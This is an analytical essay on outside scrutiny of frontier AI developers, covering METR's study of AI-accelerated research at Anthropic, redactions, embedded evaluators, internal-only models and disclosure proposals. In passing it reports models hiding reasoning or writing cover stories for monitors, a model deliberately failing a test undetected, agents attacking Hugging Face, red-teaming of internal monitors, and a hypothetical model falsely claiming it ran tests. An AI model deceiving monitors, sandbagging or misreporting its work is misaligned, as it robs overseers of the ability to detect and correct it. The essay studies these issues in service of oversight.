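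Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, came close to METR's answer using a number that Anthropic had published. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. To estimate the effect on researchers' total output, Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and tried several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

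Kwa published this in July, before METR's study of Anthropic began. He said that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had. His result depends heavily on the quality of the code, since AI agents may write longer programs to do the same work. It also measures researchers' output, whereas METR measured how fast the models improved. A company can double its researchers' output without its models improving twice as fast if the researchers are running out of easy improvements or have to wait for computing power.

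Experts had good reasons to distrust what the company's staff said about themselves. When Anthropic reported a median self-estimated gain of two times among heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan suggested that the number was inflated. wunan agreed, because an earlier METR study had found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work. But outsiders still couldn't tell an exaggerated report from an accurate one. METR could compare the staff's claims with several other kinds of evidence.

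### Did Anthropic's August report mislead readers?

METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI had accelerated the company's research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in that version that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed.

This doesn't obviously contradict METR's published figures. If AI caused 80% of a speedup from 1 to 1.9, its share alone would bring the rate to about 1.7. But METR compares the present with a period when AI was already helping Anthropic somewhat, so the full effect of AI would be larger than that. The August report also assessed models from mid-July, while METR's estimate is for October.

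So METR's criticism must rest at least partly on evidence the public can't see. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Readers know the report gave too low an impression, but they don't know how far off it was or which passages to distrust.

The difference could affect what Anthropic has to do under its own rules. METR found that the July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. She wrote that, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

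### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that wasn't already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence for them.

The redactions covered the detailed description of the data METR had seen, so only a summary is public. They also covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. METR published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

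A right to redact does not always lead to such heavy redaction. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, readers asked whether redactions had affected its conclusions. Lucas Sato replied on LessWrong that they had not. Sato said the public version left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. Readers of the GPT-5 report could follow most of the argument. In the Anthropic report, they can follow the part about the capabilities index but must trust METR on much of the rest.

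METR accepts this criticism. Infobae reports that METR acknowledges its report doesn't make the evidence transparent, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it ideally should. METR's reputation for careful work is a reason to trust that judgement. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it, so another competent group might have read it differently.

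### Would publishing the evidence help other developers?

In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish, who is also the Anthropic executive responsible for its safety framework, defended the redactions. He argued that an account of exactly what drives the speedup is commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing, though he thought it had made the right decision.

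His argument is strong for some kinds of evidence. If Anthropic had found a way for agents to run a certain kind of experiment much more cheaply, a competitor might copy it within weeks. A reader doesn't need to know the method to understand that progress has sped up. If faster progress across the industry is dangerous, keeping the method secret could benefit the public as well as Anthropic.

The argument is weaker for evidence about obstacles. Anyone who wants to predict the next year would benefit from knowing whether Anthropic will soon run short of data or of computing power for experiments. A competitor would usually learn less from hearing that there is no shortage than from seeing a training method, although it might learn which investments were worth making. Anthropic could perhaps have left some of this analysis in the report without much danger, but outsiders can't judge that without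 reading what it took out.

Anthropic also let METR publish the conclusions that might interest a competitor most. These were that AI has probably helped Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast, and that METR saw no major obstacle ahead. Other developers could take this as a reason to use AI more heavily in their own research. McCandlish's defence therefore depends on how much more the unpublished details would have encouraged them.

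Either of his reasons can justify the same redaction, so readers can't tell how often the commercial one was decisive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it had its business to protect as well as public safety. SB 53 requires developers to explain redactions in their own safety documents, but that requirement doesn't mention outside evaluators' reports.

McCandlish's argument is a good reason to keep some details from the public, but not to make METR the only outside group that can check them. Government testers such as UK AISI already handle confidential information from several developers, and could check METR's interpretation without revealing useful details to competitors. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report. Anthropic could also publish parts of it later, once its methods have changed and the details are less useful to competitors.

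### Reviews where METR learned less

METR had raised related problems in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the wording problematic, and concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

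Anthropic's summary of the survey also contained an error. METR pointed out that it had counted one missing answer as a negative one. One answer could matter in a small survey, and a reader who saw only the summary couldn't have found the mistake. METR recommended larger and more precise surveys, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that might show acceleration earlier.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&amp;D" section*, Anthropic's report relied substantially on private evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, so it could consider separately whether the report's conclusion was true and whether the published report gave readers enough reason to believe it. An outside reader can often notice a weak argument, but usually can't tell whether the company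 has better evidence that it hasn't published.

Access to a model doesn't always produce a clear result either. In June, METR published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. METR had the less restricted version that OpenAI had provided, but still didn't think it had robustly measured how long a task the model could complete. An evaluator also needs tests that are hard enough and measure what they are supposed to, and no company can supply these just by granting access. In the Anthropic study, METR had many kinds of evidence, so it didn't have to depend on one set of tests.

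METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by examining how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Outsiders could read the agents' private reasoning only if OpenAI agreed to share the records, so METR needed the company's cooperation. It published its findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. METR accepted no payment for the inquiry and lists it as a partnership, the label it also uses for evaluations done with a company's help.

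An attorney general can demand documents, whereas an invited investigator normally sees only what the company agrees to provide. Although METR was invited, it could still speak to legislators. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the incident to the US Senate on 30 September, according to METR's *Updates*.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator could learn things that METR's eleven-week study might have missed. METR arrived with a few questions and asked for data to answer them. Someone who works inside a company for longer can notice a problem that nobody outside had thought to ask about. She might see staff argue over a threshold before they settle on the wording of a system card, or watch a manager respond to a bad test result. The documents and tests in the earlier sections reveal little about this kind of conduct.

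In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators at the leading developers and named METR as a suitable organisation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported independent evaluators with access like an employee's and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. McCandlish says METR's study began well before this commitment and is separate from it, but he thinks the study shows why such evaluators are useful.

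Anthropic has since given six METR researchers employee-level access, according to UA.News, and OpenAI has promised four outside assessors deeper access. These arrangements are new, and there is little public evidence yet of what the evaluators have learned or how much of it they will be able to publish.

Shlegeris pointed out that technical staff know less than the chief executive, and an evaluator with the same access as an ordinary engineer would too. To assess how a company makes its most serious decisions, she might need to attend senior meetings or read messages that most employees never see.

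She might also become less independent. Working beside the same people every day could make her reluctant to embarrass them, and she might come to share their assumptions about which risks are normal. Her employer could reduce this danger by rotating its evaluators and having colleagues outside the company review their conclusions. But those colleagues would need to see enough of the evidence to disagree, so strict secrecy would make their review less useful.

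An embedded evaluator helps outside researchers only if she can pass on what she learns. If she discovers how a company's character training fails but can't publish the finding, a researcher elsewhere might spend a year rediscovering the problem.

### How much confidence can an audit give?

An "outside audit" of a company can mean very different things. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from a group led by the nonprofit AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), tries to make the differences clear with four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them. The proposal recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

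The levels describe how confident people can be in an auditor's conclusion. METR's study went well beyond a short test of one model, drawing on private records, interviews and data about the whole company. But it addressed a narrow set of questions, and Anthropic's own staff collected much of the data. A determined effort to deceive METR would probably have succeeded, so the study falls well short of the fourth level. There is no sign that Anthropic attempted this, but a government that wanted to use such a study to enforce a law or a treaty would have to consider the possibility.

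The public doesn't necessarily learn more from an audit with a higher level of assurance. Outside researchers will learn only what the auditors can publish, as with the audits Illinois will require.

### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the evaluator?

Anthropic invited METR, decided what to show it and had the final word on which evidence it could publish. METR's independence came from reaching its own conclusions, being able to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and taking no payment. Anthropic did give it free tokens to run its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

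METR can afford to refuse payment because donations fund it. According to METR, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months before mid-August 2026. But it couldn't do this kind of work without a company's permission. A company could punish an unwelcome report by not inviting METR back, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the company would need anyone's approval to do so.

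METR's record is somewhat reassuring. It criticised Anthropic's risk report in May, and Anthropic still gave it more access in August. In November it contradicted the impression given by another Anthropic report. However, the public sees this record only because companies kept letting METR in. If another evaluator had lost its access after a harsh private review, outsiders might never have found out.

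Someone other than the company's management could choose the evaluator. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose the board, might do this. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that the Trust had the authority to ask for an outside review of the August report but hadn't used it. METR later reviewed two sections of the report, but the Trust could have appointed a reviewer that management would not have picked. A regulator could also assign auditors from an approved list, with all the developers paying into a common fund, so that no developer could reward a lenient auditor with more work or dismiss a strict one.

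Staffing seems a smaller obstacle than getting the companies' permission. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of work for one person. At that rate, the same study at five companies would take one person less than three years, not counting the time of the companies' own staff. METR's new funding should easily cover that, but the other four companies would still have to agree. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, and outsiders have no comparable study of how much AI is speeding up research at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

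A safety researcher who wants private information could join an evaluator such as METR. She might see evidence from several developers over a few years without having to make their models more capable. She would probably learn less about training than an engineer who runs experiments at one developer every day, and would see the most sensitive data only if assigned to a project that used it. METR's assessment of Anthropic used the equivalent of two and a half people, so even at an evaluator with exceptional access, few jobs would have given her a close view of that data.

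## How much do outsiders learn about models used only inside the company?

METR's estimate for Anthropic drew on the scores of models that nobody outside the company could use. System cards, California's transparency reports and most government tests are tied to a public release, so a developer can use a model internally without any of them. Large developers must send California summaries of the risks of internal use, but these are confidential. Outside researchers have to rely on voluntary risk reports, evaluators invited by the companies, and leaks.

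### Risks that start before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that a powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, even before it is released. Someone could steal its weights, or an employee could misuse it in secret. The model itself, working as an agent on the company's systems, might sabotage research, copy its weights to other computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. Developers' safety policies at the time concentrated on testing models before release, much as manufacturers test cars, toys and medical devices. This makes sense when the main danger is to the customer, but some of these harms could happen while the model is still in training, so a test just before release would come too late.

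METR also considered which steps a company can reverse. A company can end the risks of using a model by withdrawing it from sale or telling staff to stop using it, but once the model has been trained, a thief can take the weights even if nobody is using them. METR therefore compared AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which have to take strong precautions long before anyone deploys anything.

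Mills (2026) points out in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models carried out that year's attack on Hugging Face. A company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one, so the public may hear about one model when staff are already working with its successor.

Besides having models that outsiders can't use, companies run their AIs with vastly more computing power, according to Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes. Even a model on sale to the public may therefore achieve things inside the company that no customer sees.

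### Mythos Preview: published results, restricted access

Anthropic published a lot about Claude Mythos Preview without letting most people use it. Going by the dates in Anthropic's system card, its staff had a head start of six weeks, somewhat longer than the month that Shlegeris gave. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, also gives a figure of at least six weeks. The difference is small, but it affects the most recent of the leads that Shlegeris cited as evidence that leads had shortened.

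Anthropic said in its risk assessment that its staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic work, and that some customers had access through a limited research preview. Everyone else had only the system card and UK AISI's test results.

These documents were nearly as useful as access to the model for researchers forecasting AI progress, but much less useful for anyone who wanted to know whether the model's written reasoning could be trusted, because that required running their own experiments.

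### Two models that no customer had

Anthropic's August risk report described two models used only inside the company. The report was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes its main passages about the models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic didn't expect to use it widely even internally. Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and noticeably better for internal work, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

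Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). So Model 2's existence is weak evidence that Anthropic was hoarding its best work. But staff used it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding, agentic tasks and generating data. A model can affect how fast a company moves or what can go wrong there even if the company never plans to release it. Outsiders can't tell how many other exploratory models Anthropic had, or whether staff used any of those heavily.

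The August report also contained bad news about safety at Anthropic. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic confirmed the change in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and attributed it to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The report has a section on unmonitored, unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources. It also covers a failure in safeguards against biological weapons, which The Next Web described in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Filters that should have blocked dangerous help did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Nobody could have discovered this by testing the public version of Claude, where the filters may have worked perfectly.

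Anthropic published all this voluntarily, but slowly. The report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. SiliconANGLE says Anthropic issues these reports every three to six months, so the next would appear between mid-November and mid-February. If staff had started using a new model on 16 July, Anthropic might not have mentioned it until then, four to seven months later. That is longer than any lead insiders had with Mythos Preview, and probably longer than their lead with most models on public sale. The public learned about the missing filters about fifteen months after the problem began, though some of that time may have passed before Anthropic itself noticed.

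Anthropic was also less sure of its own judgement than before. It said its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models' capabilities. Outsiders can learn from disclosure only what the company itself knows, so Anthropic's uncertainty also limited what it could tell them.

### Do staff think their strongest models are safe to release?

On 24 November, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. According to these sources, the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning, or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring that reasoning. Staff have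 debated whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but they aren't a representative sample of the companies' thousands of employees. Some of the sources are outside the companies, and people who are worried have more reason to talk to a journalist. The headline also overstated the reporting by describing the models as "too powerful to ever release", when some of the insiders thought the problem was fixable.

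The public documents support some of these claims better than others. Anthropic confirmed in its August report that it had a stronger model than it was selling, but called it only "somewhat" stronger. This doesn't contradict Mills, because Anthropic finished training at least two more models between August and October. The claim about hidden reasoning is plausible given OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI reported that Astra could deliberately fail a test without its monitors noticing. But OpenAI went on to release Astra, and neither company seems to have published similar results for the models Mills's sources were discussing.

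Company leaders have said a little about their unreleased models on the record. In August, Sam Altman told a newsletter writer that OpenAI's were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That phrase could describe anything from a minor flaw to a serious danger. In reply to Mills, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", a point METR had made in January 2025. Anthropic also said it had delayed the main phase of training for a recent model to improve security.

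If companies use the models that their staff consider most dangerous only internally, disclosure rules triggered by release will produce the least information about those models.

### Is the gap widening, as Shlegeris expected?

In May, Shlegeris predicted that employees' information advantage would shrink for a while, because competition pushes companies to release their models quickly, and then possibly become much larger. It would grow if one company's AIs sped up its research so much that it pulled clearly ahead and could stop releasing its best models without losing its lead. He expected releases to slow and gossip to dwindle just when a two-month information advantage mattered most, so the public might hear about a decision on safety only after it was irreversible.

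The first part of the forecast has been only partly correct. Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing new models through the summer and autumn, as he expected, but both also had stronger models that they had not released.

The second part requires that AI speed up a company's research. This now seems true at Anthropic, where METR estimates a speedup of 1.9 times. But neither company appears to have stopped releasing its best models because it was safely ahead. Mills describes the same debate at two competing companies, prompted by staff fears that the models are unsafe.

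The government is another cause that Shlegeris didn't mention. In June the White House asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of GPT-5.6, after a similar directive forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

How long the gap is likely to last depends partly on why a company withholds its model. A company that withholds a model because it is far ahead has to release it when a rival catches up. A company that can't make its model safe doesn't face that pressure, and if its rival has the same problem, both may keep their best models internal for years. Competition could even encourage this, because each would still want to use its model to speed up research.

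Shlegeris also worried that companies would sell finished products instead of direct access to a model, so that outsiders would learn less about how the model works. Mills reports that some people see this as a solution, in which the strongest models would stay inside the companies and customers would get products for business, science or mathematics. Outsiders have already seen an example. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians can check such a proof line by line without learning anything about how the model behaves when it isn't being observed.

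Gossip still reaches outsiders, however, or Mills could not have written her story. Shlegeris had also said that a visible incident might lead regulators and employees to push for more openness. Since the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic has given METR's staff access similar to its own employees', and OpenAI has promised outside assessors more access. Outsiders have fallen further behind in what they can use and test, and sooner than Shlegeris expected, but they have learned more about internal models from reports and evaluators than they could have a year earlier.

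### What should companies report whether or not they release a model?

In its January 2025 essay, METR recommended that developers test models for dangerous capabilities before staff use them widely. It also wanted developers to publish their policies for deciding when to scale up, disclosing dangerous capabilities, and reducing the risks of development and internal use. Stronger protection for whistleblowers would give the public some assurance that companies followed these policies. Outsiders would therefore learn mainly what a company intended to do, plus whatever it chose to disclose about a particular model.

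METR's March 2025 comment to the White House focused more on the government's needs. METR suggested that officials prepare to require reports on training runs and deployments above some size, in case this became justified, and that they measure how far leading developers had automated their research. That June, METR returned to the public's needs in *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, and it has since made a more concrete proposal for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI.

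In the later proposal, developers work with METR to produce and share evidence on three questions. The first is what can be learned about alignment from a developer's internal incidents, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of something worse. The second is whether the developer's agents could do serious harm undetected, and the third is how much AI is speeding up research. Answering these questions requires evidence about what is happening inside the company, which a published policy can't provide.

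Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose that whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it should write a risk report and argue that the model is safe to use. They designed their format so that one report would satisfy SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code.

| Proposal | What the developer reports | Who learns it | When |
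|---|---|---|---|
| METR's essay, January 2025 | Policies on scaling up, internal use and dangerous capabilities | The public, with some details delayed or withheld | No set schedule |
| METR's comment, March 2025 | Large training runs and deployments | The US government | When a run or deployment passes a set size |
| METR's loss-of-control proposal | Evidence on internal incidents, monitoring and research speed | METR, which informs the public | Two exercises in 2026 so far |
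| Maheshwari and colleagues | Risks of internal use and the case that they are acceptable | Regulators, with less sensitive parts for the public | At each substantially more capable or riskier internal deployment |

The hypothetical model Heron, which engineers began using on 1 February and which went on sale on 1 July, shows how much depends on what triggers disclosure. If the government required reports on large training runs, it would have known about Heron before February, but perhaps not how the model behaved. Under the think tank's proposal, regulators would have had a full risk report at about the time the engineers started, three months before California's quarterly summary. Under METR's approach, the public might have learned about Heron in spring or not until autumn, depending on when METR next visited. During that visit, METR would have examined Heron's break-in at another firm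 as an internal incident, even if the company had decided that California's law didn't require a report.

Each trigger also has a weakness. A company could build a more dangerous version of an existing model without a large new training run, so a trigger based on such runs could miss it. Under the "substantially more capable" trigger, the developer judges whether a model qualifies. Model 2 would have been a hard case, since Anthropic called it a noticeable improvement but only somewhat more capable. Several such improvements could add up to a large one without any of them requiring a report. METR's approach avoids this problem, but it depends on the company's consent.

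Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants companies to be far more open than any of these proposals would make them. Shlegeris cites Kokotajlo's call for "radical transparency" as an example of what pressure from regulators and employees might lead to, but thinks its extreme versions need political will that doesn't exist. He considers SB 53's confidential reports a weak version of the same idea, and sees plausible intermediate steps that would give him some of the private information he wants.

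### Would companies stop looking for problems?

A company that must report whatever it finds has a reason not to look, because it would have to explain its findings to a regulator or a court. A company that searches carefully may also look worse than a careless competitor, because it reports more incidents.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its models and reported three security incidents. Rep. Casar's office then published a follow-up letter complaining that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about them. The letter asked which models, dates and kinds of test the review covered, whether Anthropic could now say there were no other incidents, and how close one model had come to obtaining money. These are good questions, because a rate of one incident in about 47,000 runs means little unless readers know what the runs were. But a company that had never done the review would have had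 no incident rate to defend.

If a company only has to report the problems it discovers, it can avoid reporting by not looking for them. Maheshwari and colleagues propose requiring companies to argue at regular intervals that their internal models are safe. This would make that harder, because a company would have to describe how it looked for problems. A rule could also punish companies more heavily for concealing incidents than for having them.

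Outsiders can also do some of the checking. In the spring, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR reported similar results in October, after one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring. No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to allow these tests, so at least these two companies were willing to have outsiders find flaws. They might be less willing if each flaw could lead to a fine.

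A company can train a model until it stops visibly misbehaving, which reduces the number of incidents whether or not the model has become safer. A regulator who rewarded low counts would encourage such training. METR therefore proposes asking whether training has suppressed evidence of worse misalignment, as well as how many incidents there were.

### Can companies report without giving away secrets?

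Developers also fear that reports will help competitors and thieves. METR accepted in its essay that transparency sometimes conflicts with security, and that keeping a model's existence secret offers some protection. It compared the solution to how security researchers handle a newly discovered software flaw, which they disclose responsibly rather than immediately.

Companies could give different readers different amounts of detail. Maheshwari and colleagues propose sending regulators information about threats from a company's own staff and leaving most of it out of the public summary. Anthropic already does something similar. In its February sabotage risk report, the company said it had removed text that could help people misuse its models, and commercially sensitive text whose publication would not bring a comparable public benefit. Its technical staff could read the full version, and it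 planned to show the removed text to some outside reviewers. The weakness is that Anthropic itself weighed the public benefit against its own commercial interest.

The arrangement Anthropic announced in October for METR's six embedded researchers limits the company's discretion over what they can learn and publish. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. In the study published in November, by contrast, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, so METR's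 future reports under the new terms should contain more evidence.

How much companies need to redact may also depend on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The heavily redacted November study covered one company. Perhaps evidence about whether agents misbehave is less useful to competitors than evidence about what makes research faster. If so, commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding evidence about misbehavior.

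Even a well-designed system of this kind leaves most researchers with conclusions they can't check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this matters more for AI than discussions of audits usually suggest, because an auditor needs a settled standard and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether they have simply trained their models to do well on those tests. Better methods will have to come from researchers criticising one another's evidence, and only a handful can do so if the evidence stays with regulators and invited evaluators.

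Her argument doesn't require a company to publish everything. Other researchers could criticise a test of a company's monitoring if they knew how the testers ran it, how often the agents went undetected and what the monitors missed. The company could publish those details once it had fixed the flaws, with little risk of helping a competitor train a better model.

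## What can still be learned or done only from a job inside?

If companies published the details of their monitoring tests, as Cotra wants, more researchers could find the flaws in them. They would still know little about how the companies combine safety training with a model's other training, which Shlegeris wanted to know, or about how managers behave when a test goes badly. Companies could publish much more about both, but some of what their staff know would be hard to put in a report even if nobody wanted to hide it.

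### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier, trains it to be honest and then trains it with rewards on long coding tasks. After the second stage, Heron's output starts to include false claims that it ran tests. The engineers try mixing honesty examples into the coding stage, then changing the reward, and finally moving the honesty training to the end. The last change works, and the company publishes the final recipe with its test results.

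A reader learns what worked, but not that the first remedy seemed to succeed for two days, that one engineer became suspicious because Heron's answers had got shorter, or that the team isn't sure why the last remedy worked. The engineers left these details out because they couldn't guess which ones a stranger would need, not because they wanted to conceal them. The suspicious engineer might not even be able to explain what else looked wrong to her. This is tacit knowledge, meaning skill or judgement that people use but can't fully state.

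One reply to Shlegeris's post explained the problem by comparing two ways of training an AI by reward. The AI can learn from records of what another system did, or it can act for itself and learn from the results. A researcher who reads a company's records learns the first way. She can't find out what would have happened if the engineers had tried her idea, and she gets no feedback on her own mistakes.

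Companies could reduce the problem by publishing failed experiments and complete logs. Outsiders can also gain tacit knowledge by training open models, talking to mentors on a fellowship, or hiring people who have left a frontier developer. But experience with a small open model may not transfer to a much larger one trained differently.

How a company handles bad news is just as hard to write down. A company can publish its rules for raising a concern, and even the minutes of the meeting where it decided to release a model, but an employee may have seen her manager react to a dozen smaller problems before that meeting. She knows whether deadlines moved and whether colleagues stopped raising objections. If the company published its minutes, managers might have the frank discussion somewhere else.

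Outsiders often learn whether a company is keeping its promises only when someone resigns. OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, but outsiders couldn't see whether the team was getting it. In spring 2024 several senior members left, citing a lack of support. According to 80,000 Hours, the team had reportedly not been given access to that computing power. 80,000 Hours advises people considering a job at a developer to look at its spending and deals as well as what its staff say, because companies select employees who believe in their decisions.

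### What would full disclosure leave?

Suppose every developer published its training code, experiment logs, incident records, meeting minutes and everything else except its models' weights. A university researcher reads that Heron's honesty training fails on tasks longer than an hour, and she thinks of a remedy. To test it properly, she needs Heron or a model like it, and enough computing power to repeat part of the training several times. She would also like to question the engineer who ran the original experiments. If her remedy works, she has to persuade the company to use it.

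The insider-knowledge argument for taking the job would have failed completely, because she could read everything from her university. She would still have good reasons to take it, because there she could use Heron and the company's computers, ask the engineer questions over lunch, and have a manager whose job included arguing for her remedy.

| Reason to work inside | Would full disclosure replace it? | Partial substitute outside |
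|---|---|---|
| Stronger models | No | Deeper access for chosen researchers; open-weight models some months later |
| Computing power | No | Grants and fellowships |
| Infrastructure for experiments | Partly, if the company published its code | Open-source tools |
| Collaborators | Partly, since she could read their work but not question them | Mentors and joint projects |
| Influence on decisions | Partly, since outsiders could criticise decisions sooner | Regulators, evaluators and public pressure |

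Some researchers who have worked at these companies say that more computing power lets them run more small experiments as well as larger ones, and that colleagues answer questions quickly. They disagree about whether those answers are better than a good outside team's. Insiders can draw on unpublished knowledge, which might make their answers better, so access to collaborators is partly an informational benefit.

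Influence over the company is the most doubtful benefit of a job inside. In 2023, 80,000 Hours listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards among the main advantages of such a job. In the August 2024 version of its guide, it dropped this from the list and added that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. Between the two versions, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, accusing him of dishonesty, and he returned after employees threatened to leave. Staff therefore had a lot of power when they acted together, but they used it to reverse the board's decision. A new employee who wants more caution can't assume that her colleagues will use their power as she would.

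### The disagreement about taking these jobs

The case for joining is strongest for someone who would work directly on reducing catastrophic risks. A frontier developer needs people to secure its weights, test its models and decide when a release is too dangerous. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these roles are among the best available, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. Good practice can also spread between companies, and Anthropic's 2023 policy on scaling up its models seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, an outside researcher may not have time to publish a method, convince a company that it works and wait for the company to adopt it.

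Opponents reply that these companies mainly produce more capable AI, and that safety work helps them sell it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model's behavior, began as a way to align models with what people want and helped turn them into popular products. Opponents also argue that no company knows how to control an AI much more intelligent than people, so making today's models acceptable helps companies continue towards building one they can't control. A researcher's good intentions don't change what her employer does with her results. She could instead work on policy, or at an independent group such as Redwood Research, which pioneered AI control before the companies took it up.

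80,000 Hours calls the argument about speeding up AI very powerful and accepts that human feedback has arguably sped up the field. It still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance, though it says people disagree about which. Better disclosure wouldn't settle this, because both sides could read every document at Anthropic and still disagree about whether a safer Claude makes a catastrophe less likely or merely brings more powerful models sooner. But it would make outside work more productive, so a job inside would have to offer more to be worth its drawbacks.

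Some people add that if a careful researcher turns down the job, the company will hire someone who cares less about safety. 80,000 Hours doesn't think this excuses harmful work, because a job offer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate. The same reasoning supports taking a useful safety job, which the applicant would probably also do better. So what the job involves matters a lot, and 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for roles aimed at reducing catastrophic risks to try out for other roles.

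Surveys haven't resolved the question. For an article on whether people worried about AI should be open to roles that also advance its capabilities, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed and knew to have a range of views. Eleven replied, and they disagreed. Eleven replies are too few to show what experts generally think, and the question they answered wasn't about private information. Nobody seems to have surveyed people who joined or left frontier developers about how much gaining or losing access to inside knowledge changed their work.

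### What insiders miss

Employees see mainly their own company, and only part of that. They also can't freely use what they know to help others. If an engineer hears that an outside group is about to repeat an experiment that failed at her company, she may have to keep quiet. Teams differ a lot in how much they collaborate with outsiders, so an applicant could reasonably ask about this before accepting an offer.

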